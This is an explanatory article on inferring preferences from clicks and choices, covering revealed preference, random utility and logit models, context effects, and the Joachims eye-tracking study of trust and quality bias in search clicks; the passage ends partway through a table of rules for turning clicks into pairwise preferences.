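# Learning from human choices: clicks and votes as noisy evidence of preference

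## Choices, ratings and the utility behind them

Learning from human choices is the branch of machine learning that treats what people choose as evidence of what they want. Most of these choices are small, such as clicking on a search result, upvoting a post or renting a film from a list. Computers record them in huge numbers at almost no cost, and engineers use them to train search engines, recommender systems and, more recently, language models. *Learning and Optimizing with Preferences* (Ailon, 2013) points out that economists, statisticians and psychologists studied choices for centuries before there were clicks to record.

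A user types a query into a search engine, gets seven results, and clicks the first, third and fifth. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) use this case to examine what the engine's operators can conclude about the seven pages.

Suppose a user clicks the first, third and fifth of seven listed pages. Each click could be an absolute judgment that the page is good, like a rating of "relevant" or "four stars". A more cautious interpretation is that the third page looked better than the second, because a user who reads from the top saw the second page first and didn't click it. By the same reasoning, the fifth looked better than the second and the fourth. These three relative judgments leave 18 of the 21 possible pairs unordered. We can't infer anything about the first page, which has no skipped page above it, or about the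 sixth and seventh, which the user may never have read.

One reason to use the relative reading, even though it yields so little, is that the absolute reading wrongly assumes that a click depends only on the clicked page. If all seven pages are poor, the user may still click the ones that look least poor, and the operators would record three bad pages as good. If the engine puts an excellent page second, the user may no longer click the third page, even though that page hasn't changed. Joachims and colleagues argue that a sound absolute reading would have to account for the user's trust in the engine and the overall quality of the results, both of which are hard to measure. The relative reading also makes an assumption, that the user looked at the second page, but researchers can check it by tracking users' eyes.

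### Preference and utility

A preference is one person's ordering of options, such as tea over coffee. Preferences always compare options, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes them from terms such as "good", which evaluate one item at a time. Clicking the third result after passing over the second has the form of a preference.

Utility is a number that represents how much an option is worth to a person. Nobody observes it directly, so economists and engineers infer it from choices. How much the number means depends on its scale, and on an ordinal scale only the order counts. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, explains this with a woman named Jill, who lists her options on lined paper. She puts better options on higher rows and ties on the same row. Any numbers that rise with the rows can serve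 as her utilities. If she lists a banana above an apple, 2 and 1 represent her preference, and so do 900 and 3.

On a cardinal scale, the distances between values are meaningful as well as their order. In Celsius, for example, 43° is as much hotter than 41° as 29° is than 27°. Length also allows ratios, so twelve metres is twice six. To put preferences on a scale with meaningful distances, Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles. If Jill's best option is set at 1 and her worst at 0, an option that attracts her exactly as much as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst has a utility of 0.7. Search engines don't offer their users gambles, so a single click is ordinal evidence at most. Anyone who averages star ratings treats them as cardinal, assuming that the step from two stars to three is worth as much as the step from four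 to five for every rater.

Some preferences have no utility function behind them. An ordinal utility function exists only if preferences are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (whoever ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. Her preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

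Near-ties cause a different problem. In a line of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but the first and last taste clearly different. One solution is to assume that a person prefers A to B only when the gap in utility exceeds a threshold, $u(A) - u(B) > \delta$. An observer then learns very little from a choice between two almost equal options, however carefully the person made it.

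### What a choice reveals

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and leave mental states out of economics, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". The idea became known as revealed preference. A person who takes x when she could have had y reveals that she likes x at least as well as y. To keep such inferences from contradicting each other, the weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if she chooses x from a set that includes y, she never chooses only y from any set that includes both. If her choices obey strong enough rules of this kind, an economist can in principle build her complete ranking from them.

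A person's choice of x over y shows that she prefers x only if she knew y was available. In Hausman's example from *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo poisons himself because he believes Juliet is dead, when she is only drugged. He could have eloped with her, so a strict reading of his choice implies that he preferred death. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) similarly object in *Revealed Attention* that the standard argument wrongly assumes shoppers consider every available brand. They infer attention and preference together, assuming that removing an option a person never noticed does not change which other options she notices. So if removing y from the shelf changes what she buys, she must have noticed y, and her earlier purchase of x shows that she preferred x to y.

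A choice is evidence of what a person likes only if she chose by preference among the options. At a dinner party, Erna can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If the basket also held an orange, she would take the apple, because doing so would no longer be impolite. Read naively, her choices contradict each other, though her taste for apples is the same in both cases.

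Hausman concludes that economists cannot define preference as choice, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Some economists reply that their discipline should not concern itself with mental processes. This dispute matters less to the operators of a search engine, who need choices only as evidence of preferences, given some assumption about what the user saw and believed. Hausman grants that nobody doubts choices can provide such evidence.

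### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a response to a request, such as a rating or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records while people use it, such as clicks, scrolling and time spent reading. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) explain that implicit feedback is cheaper, far more plentiful and no burden to the user, but harder to interpret and potentially noisy. Users rarely agree to rate search results, so implicit feedback is often the only realistic option.

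This distinction is separate from the one between absolute and relative judgments, and all four combinations occur:

| | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A viewer gives a film four stars | A judge says which of two answers is better |
| Implicit | A reader spends four minutes on an article, and an analyst takes this for interest | A user clicks the third result after passing over the second |

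Upvotes do not fit the table well. An upvote resembles a rating because the voter means to express approval, but nobody asks the voter for it, and voters choose which posts to vote on.

### Noise and bias

Choices contain two kinds of error, and more data reduces only one of them. That one is noise, random error that averages out, such as when a thumb slips or a tired user clicks the worse of two links. If such accidents affect all links equally, a thousand users' clicks will show an ordering that is hard to see in one user's.

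Bias is systematic error, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Suppose a search engine shows two equally good pages, one above the other. Every user sees the upper page, only half see the lower one, and users click a page they see 30% of the time. The upper page then gets clicks on about 30% of searches and the lower on about 15%. After a hundred searches, those figures are uncertain by four or five percentage points. After a million, they are accurate to a small fraction of a point, and the operators could be very confident that the upper page is better, even though the two are equally good. The tendency of items shown higher to be seen and clicked more often is called position bias. To detect it, the operators need a different kind of data, such as clicks from searches in which the two pages trade places.

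### From utility to a ranking

Error can enter at each of the six steps from what people want to what a system learns: utility, attention, choice, recorded action, inference and combined ranking.

The theory assumes that the user starts with a utility for each page. Some researchers hold that people often construct their preferences when asked, influenced by how the question is framed, in which case there is no fixed utility to recover. Even a settled preference can be a poor guide to what is good for a person. People choose out of politeness, principle or concern for others, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry casts doubt on the idea that preference can be closely tied to both choice and welfare.

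Users then read only some of the results. Joachims points out in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) that even the most relevant page has virtually no chance of a click at rank 10,000, because nobody scrolls that far. Users choose among the results they do read by the abstract, meaning the title, excerpt and address on the results page, so a useless page with a promising title can attract clicks. Users also click by mistake, which adds noise, and trust the engine's ordering, which adds bias.

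Joachims (2002) describes an entry in a click log as the query, the ranking shown and the set of links clicked. The entry does not record where the user looked or why they stopped, so someone who found the answer in an excerpt produces the same empty set of clicks as someone who gave up. If the operator stores the clicks but discards the ranking, nobody can work out which pages the user passed over.

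Preferences inferred from the entry, such as "page three over page two", are only as reliable as the assumptions about the order in which users read results and how informative the abstracts are. The combined ranking pools these preferences from many people. Of two users who type "Michael Jordan", one may want the basketball player and the other the statistician. Even if their clicks perfectly reflect what they want, the combined ranking will still disappoint one of them.

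A bias that enters at the second link will reach the sixth even if the logging is faultless and the arithmetic is correct. Engineers therefore have reason to work on the early links as well as the final algorithm.

### Joachims's proposal

In standard machine learning, somebody marks each training example with the right answer, and the algorithm learns to reproduce those labels. *Learning from Rational Behavior* (Joachims, 2014) called for learning systems that explicitly account for how people decide, what motivates them and what they are able to do. It proposed building microeconomic models of behaviour into the learning process, and designing the interaction as well as the algorithm. *Learning from Rational(\*) Behavior* (Joachims, 2015) criticised existing methods more sharply for misrepresenting the user as a "labeling subroutine".

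An engineer can deal with position bias by leaving the results page as it is, estimating how many extra clicks the top position attracts, and correcting the counts afterwards. Alternatively, the engineer can design the interaction differently, by tossing a coin for each search to decide which of two results goes on top. Both results then appear on top equally often, which improves the data before any learning begins.

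A worked case of the programme had appeared two years before the talk. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, model the user as someone who improves on what the system offers. An engine shows the ranking A, B, C, D and the user clicks B and D; the clicks suggest that the user would have preferred B, D, A, C. A film service recommends one film and the customer, after browsing, rents another. In neither case has the user found the best possible option, only a better one. Write $x$ for the query, $y$ for the ranking shown, $\bar{y}$ for the improved ranking and $y^*$ for the best one possible. The model then asks that

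$$U(x,\bar{y}) - U(x,y) \;\geq\; \alpha\,[\,U(x,y^*) - U(x,y)\,] - \xi .$$

Here $\alpha$, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user's feedback delivers. If the ranking shown is worth 4 to the user, the best possible one is worth 10 and $\alpha$ is one half, the feedback should indicate a ranking worth at least 7. The term $\xi$ is slack for when the user does worse than that. The algorithm never receives a value of $U$, only the information that the user appears to prefer $\bar{y}$ to $y$. Its aim is to keep the average shortfall $U(x,y^*) - U(x,y)$ small.

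This model requires much less of people than the textbook account of rationality does. Users only have to improve on what they are shown more often than not, without ranking everything or searching every possibility. The model assumes that the system and the user share a goal, which may not hold for a shop that earns more on some products than on others. Also, $\xi$ includes both accidental taps and a consistent bias towards items at the top of the page. Separating the two requires a theory of how often a person picks the worse of two options by chance.

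## Models that turn utility into choice probabilities

A person who likes tea better than coffee still orders coffee on some mornings. A random utility model explains this by adding a random term to each option's utility. Every time the person chooses, option $i$ has a score

$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $u_i$ is the utility, which stays fixed, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, which takes a new value each time. The person picks the option with the highest score. The chance of picking $i$ from a set of options $C$ is therefore

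$$P(i \mid C) = \Pr\left(\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_i < u_i - u_k \ \text{ for every other } k \text{ in } C\right).$$

Coffee often wins when tea is only slightly better, because a small swing in the noise reverses the order, but it rarely wins when tea is much better. With enough recorded choices, we can therefore infer how much better tea is from how often it wins.

The economist Daniel McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927 while looking for laws of how people perceive physical stimuli. McFadden points out that the noise has two interpretations. One person's tastes may vary between occasions, or a population may contain people with different but fixed tastes, each choosing once. Both lead to the same formulas. So if 62% of users pick one page over another, every user may be wavering, or 62% may firmly prefer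 the first page, and it is impossible to tell which from one choice per user.

### From noise to formulas

Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For two options this gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. With three or more options, normal noise leads to an integral that has no simple solution. In 1976 McFadden considered the general version impractical for more than four options.

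The Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, avoids this problem. The chance that a Gumbel noise term falls below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Suppose option $i$ has the score $t$. The chance that every rival scores lower is a product of such terms, one per rival. Multiplying that product by the density of $i$'s own score at $t$ gives

$$e^{u_i}\, e^{-t} \exp\left(-S e^{-t}\right), \qquad S = \sum_{k \in C} e^{u_k},$$

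and integrating over all values of $t$ leaves

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k \in C} e^{u_k}} .$$

This is the logit formula, which the psychologist Duncan Luce derived in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, without mentioning noise. McFadden reports that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only Gumbel noise (which he calls "Weibull") produces Luce's formula.

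With two options, the logit formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}} .$$

The Plackett–Luce model extends it to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. For three options,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B} + e^{u_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{u_B}}{e^{u_B} + e^{u_C}} .$$

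For most purposes, the shape of the noise matters less than the different formulas might suggest. With a utility gap of 1, Bradley–Terry predicts that the better option wins 73% of the time, and Thurstone's model with noise of the same variance predicts 71%. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) found that simulations with normal noise closely matched its theoretical results for Gumbel noise.

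### One page, several click rates

Take three pages, A, B and C, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and users who each read everything on offer and click one page. The logit formula gives these click rates, rounded to whole percentages:

| Pages shown | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62% | 38% | |
| B and C | | 62% | 38% |
| A and C | 73% | | 27% |
| A, B and C | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Page B gets 62% of the clicks when it appears with the worst page, 38% when it appears with the best and 31% when it appears with both, although its utility is always 0.5. A click rate is therefore not a rating, because it also depends on which other pages are shown. Click rates can even put pages in the wrong order. If the engine shows A only with an equally good page, A gets 50% of the clicks, so an operator who sorts pages by click rate could rank A below B if B appeared only with the worst page.

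An operator who knows which pages appeared together can still recover the utility gaps from these rates. The natural logarithm of the odds, 62 to 38, is about 0.5, which is the gap between A and B and also between B and C, so B lies halfway between the other two. To an operator who doesn't know the pairings, the 62% and the 38% look like contradictory measurements of the same page.

Rankings are noisier than single choices. Under Plackett–Luce, a user asked to rank all three pages gives the true order A, B, C only 32% of the time, and the reverse order 7% of the time.

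### What choices cannot identify

Adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice probability. If the three pages had utilities of 101, 100.5 and 100, the extra factor of $e^{100}$ would appear in both the numerator and denominator of the logit formula and cancel out. The clicks in the table are therefore equally consistent with three excellent pages and three terrible ones. The constant can also differ from query to query, so the fitted utilities of a page about tax law and a page about gardening have no common zero point. Reward models trained on comparisons have the same limitation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as absolute measuring devices.

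To fix the zero point, modellers add an outside option, such as "click nothing", and set its utility to 0. The chance of a click on page $i$ is then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{1 + \sum_k e^{u_k}} .$$

With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, about 16% of users click nothing. If each page's utility were 3 points lower, 79% would click nothing, although the remaining clicks would divide among the pages in the same proportions. The level of utility now affects the data because it changes the share of users who click nothing. Some datasets record the outside option directly. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of choice modelling with neural networks, uses hotel booking data that include a "leave" option.

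This solution assumes that leaving without a click is worth the same to every user on every query, which is doubtful in web search. If the engine starts showing a weather forecast above the results, the value of leaving without a click might rise from 0 to 1. An operator who still sets that value to 0 will conclude that every weather page has become worse by 1 point, though none has changed. Even when the assumption holds, a utility of 0 only means "as good as leaving", and leaving may be a good or a bad outcome.

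Choices also cannot separate the scale of utility from the size of the noise. If a parameter $\mu$ stands for how small the noise is, the logit formula becomes

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{\mu u_i}}{\sum_{k \in C} e^{\mu u_k}} .$$

Only the product $\mu u_i$ affects the choices, so utilities of 10, 5 and 0 with ten times the noise produce the same table as before. Modellers usually set $\mu$ to 1, but Michel Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, stresses that the parameter exists even though the data cannot identify it. The unknown scale matters when an operator compares groups. If the fitted gap between two pages is 0.5 among desktop users and 0.25 among phone users, the phone users may care half as much about the difference, or they may care just as much but choose with twice the noise.

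Unlike distances on the ordinal scale of the previous section, distances between fitted utilities have a meaning. A gap of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. All the information about distance comes from people's inconsistency. Without noise, people would choose the best option every time, however small its advantage, and their choices would reveal only an order. Fitted utilities are therefore measured relative to the amount of noise, and the data don't show how much satisfaction a unit represents.

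A model can also fit people's choices perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of pairwise choice probabilities exactly only if the log odds around every cycle add up to zero. In the table, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so they meet this condition. When people pay closer attention to some pairs than to others, the sums generally are not zero, and the fitted scores can reverse the ranking that people would reach by deliberating. A consistent habit, such as automatically favouring concise answers or familiar formats, is harder to detect because the choices can still meet the condition, and the model will then record the habit as utility. Without further assumptions, pairwise choices are not enough to distinguish what people value from what they attend to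 and what they pick by default.

### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's axiom implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available:

$$\frac{P(i \mid C)}{P(j \mid C)} = \frac{P(i \mid D)}{P(j \mid D)} \quad \text{for all sets } C \text{ and } D \text{ containing both.}$$

This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting uses the same name for a different condition, about how a voting rule combines people's rankings. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives the axiom in an equivalent form. The chance of picking an item from a large menu equals the chance that the pick falls in a smaller part of the menu containing that item, multiplied by the chance of picking the item when only that part is offered.

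IIA is convenient because it lets an analyst predict choices that nobody has been offered. If people offered A, B and C choose them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, IIA implies that people offered only A and B would choose A 89% of the time.

It also leads to a strange prediction, which the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 and which later writers retold with buses. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Commuters don't care about colour, so the two buses must have equal shares. Under IIA, the car and the blue bus must also keep equal shares, so the logit formula predicts one third for each option, which means a third of the drivers would switch to the bus. Common sense suggests that half the commuters would still drive and a quarter would take each bus.

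In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Michael Betancourt (2026) notes that the logit prediction could be right if a second bus shortened the wait. The prediction is wrong when the new option is a close substitute for only some of the old ones. Search results often include such substitutes. Suppose two pages are equally good and the engine adds a copy of the first. If users treat the copies as one option, each copy gets 25% of the clicks and the other page gets 50%. A logit model fitted to those clicks would rate the other page 0.69 points higher (the natural logarithm of 2) only because it had no copy.

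Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise doesn't help. If three options have the same utility and independent noise from the same distribution, then by symmetry each is chosen with probability one third, whatever the distribution. The false assumption is that the noise is independent. A commuter who is tired of buses this morning is tired of both colours, so the noise terms for the two buses should rise and fall together. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Hausman and Wise, 1978) proposed a workable way to estimate a model that drops the IIA restriction and allows for interdependent options and people with different tastes.

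The nested logit model instead groups the buses, so the commuter chooses first between car and bus, then between the red bus and the blue bus. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, the utility of the pair of buses is the utility of one bus plus $\ln 2 / \mu_b$, where $\mu_b$ is the scale parameter for the choice between buses. As the buses become perfect substitutes, $\mu_b$ grows and the added utility shrinks to zero, so adding a second bus no longer draws commuters away from driving. The analyst has to decide which options belong together, which is easy for buses but much harder for web pages.

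Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, from 1972, does not give each option a single utility. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its importance, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. If "car" and "bus" each have weight 1 and the two colours each have weight 0.01, the commuter almost always decides between car and bus first. Adding the red bus therefore lowers the car's share only from about 50% to 49.5%.

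### Similarity, compromise and attraction

The loss of share to a close substitute is the similarity effect, one of three ways psychologists have found that the set of options influences choices. Another, the compromise effect, favours an option between two extremes. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Itamar Simonson with cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. People offered the low and medium cameras chose each about half the time. Of those offered all three, about a quarter chose the low camera, half the medium and a quarter the high one. Adding the high camera roughly halved the low camera's share and left the medium camera's unchanged, whereas IIA requires the two to stay equally popular.

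The attraction effect occurs when adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than an existing one, makes people more likely to choose the existing one. For example, travellers might be deciding between a four-star hotel at £100 and a three-star hotel at £60. Adding another four-star hotel that is no better than the first but costs £120 makes the £100 hotel more popular, even though hardly anyone books the decoy.

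The three effects are not equally strong evidence against random utility. In every random utility model, including elimination by aspects and models with correlated noise, adding an option cannot raise the chance of choosing an existing one, because an option that scores highest among three also scores highest in any pair that includes it. Similarity effects are compatible with this rule, and so are the camera results, since the medium camera kept its half of the buyers without gaining any. An attraction effect breaks the rule if the target's share of all choices goes up, but not if the target only loses less than its rival.

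*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three effects reliably changed the share of one option relative to another, but that attraction and compromise had only weak effects on absolute shares. This is strong evidence against IIA but much weaker evidence against random utility in general. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) identified flaws in a common measure of these effects and proposed more robust tests.

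The attraction effect also depends on how the options are presented. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used methods fixed in advance and found the effect in all its conditions, though its strength varied with the order of the options and with whether participants saw numbers or graphics. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2022) reports that the effect is robust when options are described by numbers but much rarer otherwise. Decoys therefore seem more likely to matter in a list of hotels with prices and star ratings than in a list of web pages, which users judge by titles and excerpts.

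No single mechanism easily accounts for all three effects. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) studies a rule that scores options by their rank on each attribute and adds up the weighted scores. A decoy lifts the target's rank on one attribute, so the rule reproduces the attraction effect. But it can never make a compromise option the most popular choice. A camera that ranks second on both price and quality outscores the cheapest camera only if quality has more weight than price, and outscores the highest-quality camera only if price has more weight.

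### Models in which utility depends on the set

A more direct solution is to let an option's utility depend on the other options available. The most general version, the universal logit model, gives each option a separate utility in every possible set. Because it can reproduce any pattern of choices, it doesn't explain any of them. With ten options it has 4,097 free parameters, whereas plain logit has nine.

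Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, proposed a compromise with 89. In their context-dependent model, every other option $z$ in the set pushes the utility of $x$ up or down by a fixed amount $u_{xz}$:

$$P(x \mid C) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z \in C \setminus x} u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y \in C} \exp\left(\sum_{z \in C \setminus y} u_{yz}\right)} .$$

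A red bus can now reduce the appeal of a blue bus without affecting the car's. Because plain logit is a special case of this model, an analyst can test IIA by checking whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. Seshadri and colleagues ran this test on 5,029 commuting choices and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco and rejected IIA, with a p-value of $10^{-7}$.

A rejection of IIA does not prove that the options on offer change anyone's preferences. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) points out that pooled data can violate IIA even if no individual does. Suppose half the town prefers the car to any bus by odds of 9 to 1, the other half prefers any bus to the car by the same odds, and everyone follows the logit formula exactly. The town splits evenly between car and blue bus. Once the red bus arrives, 44% drive and 28% take each bus, so the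 odds of choosing the car over the blue bus rise from 1 to about 1.5. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake this for a context effect.

Other models describe options by their features and let the weights on those features vary with the set of options. In Tomlinson and Benson's *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020), a diner who sees mostly cheap restaurants cares more about speed, while one who sees mostly expensive restaurants cares more about the wine list. The weights depend on the average features of the set, so the model can handle a restaurant that nobody has seen.

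DeepHalo does something similar with a neural network, while limiting how many options can interact at once. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 275,609 hotel choices from the travel site Expedia, with up to 38 hotels in a set. On choices held back from training, it gave the hotel the customer chose a probability about 10% higher, on average, than plain logit did (for example, 11% instead of 10%). The best model without context effects was about 5% behind DeepHalo, so about half of the gain came from handling features flexibly rather than from context. On the San Francisco shopping trips, a version that let at most two other options jointly influence each option fitted almost as well as one with no such limit, so fairly simple interactions seem to capture most of the effect of context.

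Some context-dependent choices do not reveal even the direction of preference. *Comparison-based Choices* (Ugander, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2017) considers people who choose by position, like a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine. An algorithm that picks which sets to offer can learn to predict such a diner with about as many questions as sorting a list takes. It recovers the order of the wines but cannot determine which end is the top.

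Context-dependent models also need more varied data. Seshadri and colleagues proved that choices from sets of a single size cannot identify their model's parameters, however many choices there are. A search engine that always shows ten results collects this kind of data, as does a survey that only compares answers in pairs. Choices from every set of one size and every set of another are enough, unless the sets are the pairs and the full collection.

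All these models assume that the analyst knows which options the person considered, and most leave out the order in which the options appeared. A click log records which results the search engine showed and in what order, but not which ones the user read.

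## What a click on a search result shows

An eye tracker can record which results a person read before clicking, which a click log leaves out. In the 2005 study that introduced the seven-result example, Joachims and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they searched with Google. They then had other people judge the results the students had seen, so they could check whether the clicked results were better than the ones passed over.

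### The experiment

Every student answered the same ten questions. For five they had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and for the other five a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students wrote their own queries and followed any links they liked. They knew that the study was about web search, but not that the researchers were interested in the results page.

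The first phase produced usable eye-tracking data from 29 of 34 Cornell University undergraduates. The second produced usable data from 16 of another 22 students. Six of these 16 saw Google's results in the normal order, five saw them with the top two swapped, and five saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse. A server between the students and Google rearranged the pages and removed the advertisements. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected this.

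The eye tracker recorded fixations, pauses of roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds during which people take in most of what they read. An abstract counted as viewed if at least one fixation landed on it.

Five judges who were not searchers in the study then ordered the abstracts by how promising they looked, with ties allowed. In the first phase, when two judges each preferred one of two abstracts, they chose the same one 89.5% of the time. A rule for interpreting clicks could hardly be expected to agree with the judges more often than that. In the second phase, the judges ordered larger sets, covering all of a student's queries for a question, and agreement fell to 82.5%. They also judged the web pages behind those abstracts, and agreed on 86.4% of pairs.

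### What people read before clicking

Students looked at the first two abstracts almost equally often, usually within their first three fixations. They generally read from top to bottom, and their attention fell off quickly after the second result. It levelled out from about the sixth result, probably because only five or six results fitted on the screen, and people who scrolled looked at the rest fairly evenly.

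The table shows how often students had viewed each abstract before clicking the first, third or fifth result.

| Abstract viewed | Before a click on 1 | Before a click on 3 | Before a click on 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 82.6% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 95.7% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 21.7% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 18.2% |

A student who clicked the third result had usually seen the second, so it is fairly safe to infer that they passed over it. This inference is less safe further down the page. Before clicking the fifth result, students had viewed the second and the fourth each only 64% of the time. Some of these gaps are measurement error, since the tracker also missed 9% of the views of first results that students went on to click. The last column probably describes only eleven clicks, since all its percentages are multiples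 of one eleventh.

People read much less below the result they clicked than above it. When they clicked, they had seen the abstract just below that result about half of the time, and less often when that abstract was near the bottom of the screen.

### Trust bias

Students clicked the first result far more often than the second, although they looked at both about equally often. This may have been because Google put the better result first. To test this, Joachims and colleagues compared the clicks with the judges' opinions of the top two abstracts. The table shows the number of searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the two results.

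| Judges' opinion | Normal order: first clicked | Normal order: second clicked | Top two swapped: first clicked | Top two swapped: second clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 19 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Second is better | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Equally good | 9 | 1 | 11 | 3 |

If order didn't affect clicks, users would choose the better abstract equally often in either position. In the normal condition, they chose it 19 times out of 20 when it came first and only 2 out of 7 when it came second. This tendency to click a high-ranked result because the engine ranked it high is called trust bias.

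In the swapped condition, where the second result was the one Google had ranked first, students still chose the better abstract only 7 times out of 17 when it was second, against 15 out of 16 when it was first. This answers the objection that Google probably puts the better result second only when the two are nearly tied, in which case choosing the first is no great mistake. In their 2007 article, Joachims and colleagues report that chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand, in each of the two conditions. The bottom row shows that when the judges saw no difference, students chose the first result 20 times and the second 4 times.

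Relevance still affected clicks. When users in the swapped condition chose between the first and second results, they clicked the second in 7 of 17 cases where it was more relevant and in 1 of 16 where it was less relevant.

It is less clear that trust is the cause. The 2005 paper concluded that users have substantial trust in the search engine. The 2007 article concluded only that position influences clicks, and offered trust as a conjecture. The eye-tracking data support the more cautious wording, because students had looked at the second result only 57% of the time before clicking the first.

 

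Someone who stops at the first result that looks good enough and clicks it would produce part of the same pattern, even if they didn't trust Google at all.

Two later sources help separate these explanations. The economists Glick and Seabright, with co-authors, found that rank affects clicks partly by influencing what people notice, but mainly because people rely on the search engine's reputation in place of each website's. In the three experiments of *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), each step down the page cut the odds of a click on an accurate result by about 16%, so the tenth result had roughly a fifth of the odds of the first. But rank was not significantly associated with how trustworthy people considered a result's information or source. People may therefore trust the engine to put useful pages first without finding those pages more believable. Any numerical correction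 of click counts has to allow for both reading order and trust in the search engine.

### Quality bias

In the reversed condition, where the whole list was worse, students read further down, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

People in the reversed condition also clicked worse results. Joachims and colleagues gave each abstract a relevance rank, with 1 for the one the judges liked best, and looked at clicks on the top five positions. The average relevance rank of clicked results was 2.67 in the normal and swapped conditions and 3.27 in the reversed condition. A recalculation in the 2007 article, using only the normal condition for comparison, gave a smaller but still significant difference, 2.10 against 2.45. The researchers call this quality bias, meaning that what people click depends on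 the quality of the other results.

This is weaker evidence than the trust bias against treating clicks as absolute judgments. Suppose a user clicks any result the judges would rank in their top five. If the best results are at the bottom of the page, she will click worse ones on average, though her standard hasn't changed. A click could then still mean "good enough", but it couldn't serve as a score, because a click in a poor list would indicate a less relevant page than a click in a good one.

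*In Google we trust*, a companion paper by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues from the same group, reports that students scrutinised results more closely when the ranking was degraded but were still less successful.

### Five rules for extracting preferences

Because both biases distort absolute judgments, Joachims and colleagues tested five rules that turn clicks into comparisons between results on the same page. The table applies each rule to the list with clicks on results 1, 3 and 5, where "3 > 2" means the third result is better than the second.

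| Rule | A clicked result is better than... | Preferences in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Click > Skip Above | every unclicked result above it | 3 > 2, 5 > 2, 5 > 4 |
| Last Click > Skip Above | every unclicked result above it, using only the last click | 5 > 2, 5 > 4 (if 5 came last) |
| Click > Earlier Click | every result clicked before it | 1 > 3, 5 > 3, 5 > 1 (if the order was 3, 1, 5) |
| Click > Skip Previous | the unclicked result directly above it | 3 > 2, 5 > 4 |
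| Click > No-Click Next | the unclicked result directly below it | 1 > 2, 3 > 4, 5 > 6 |

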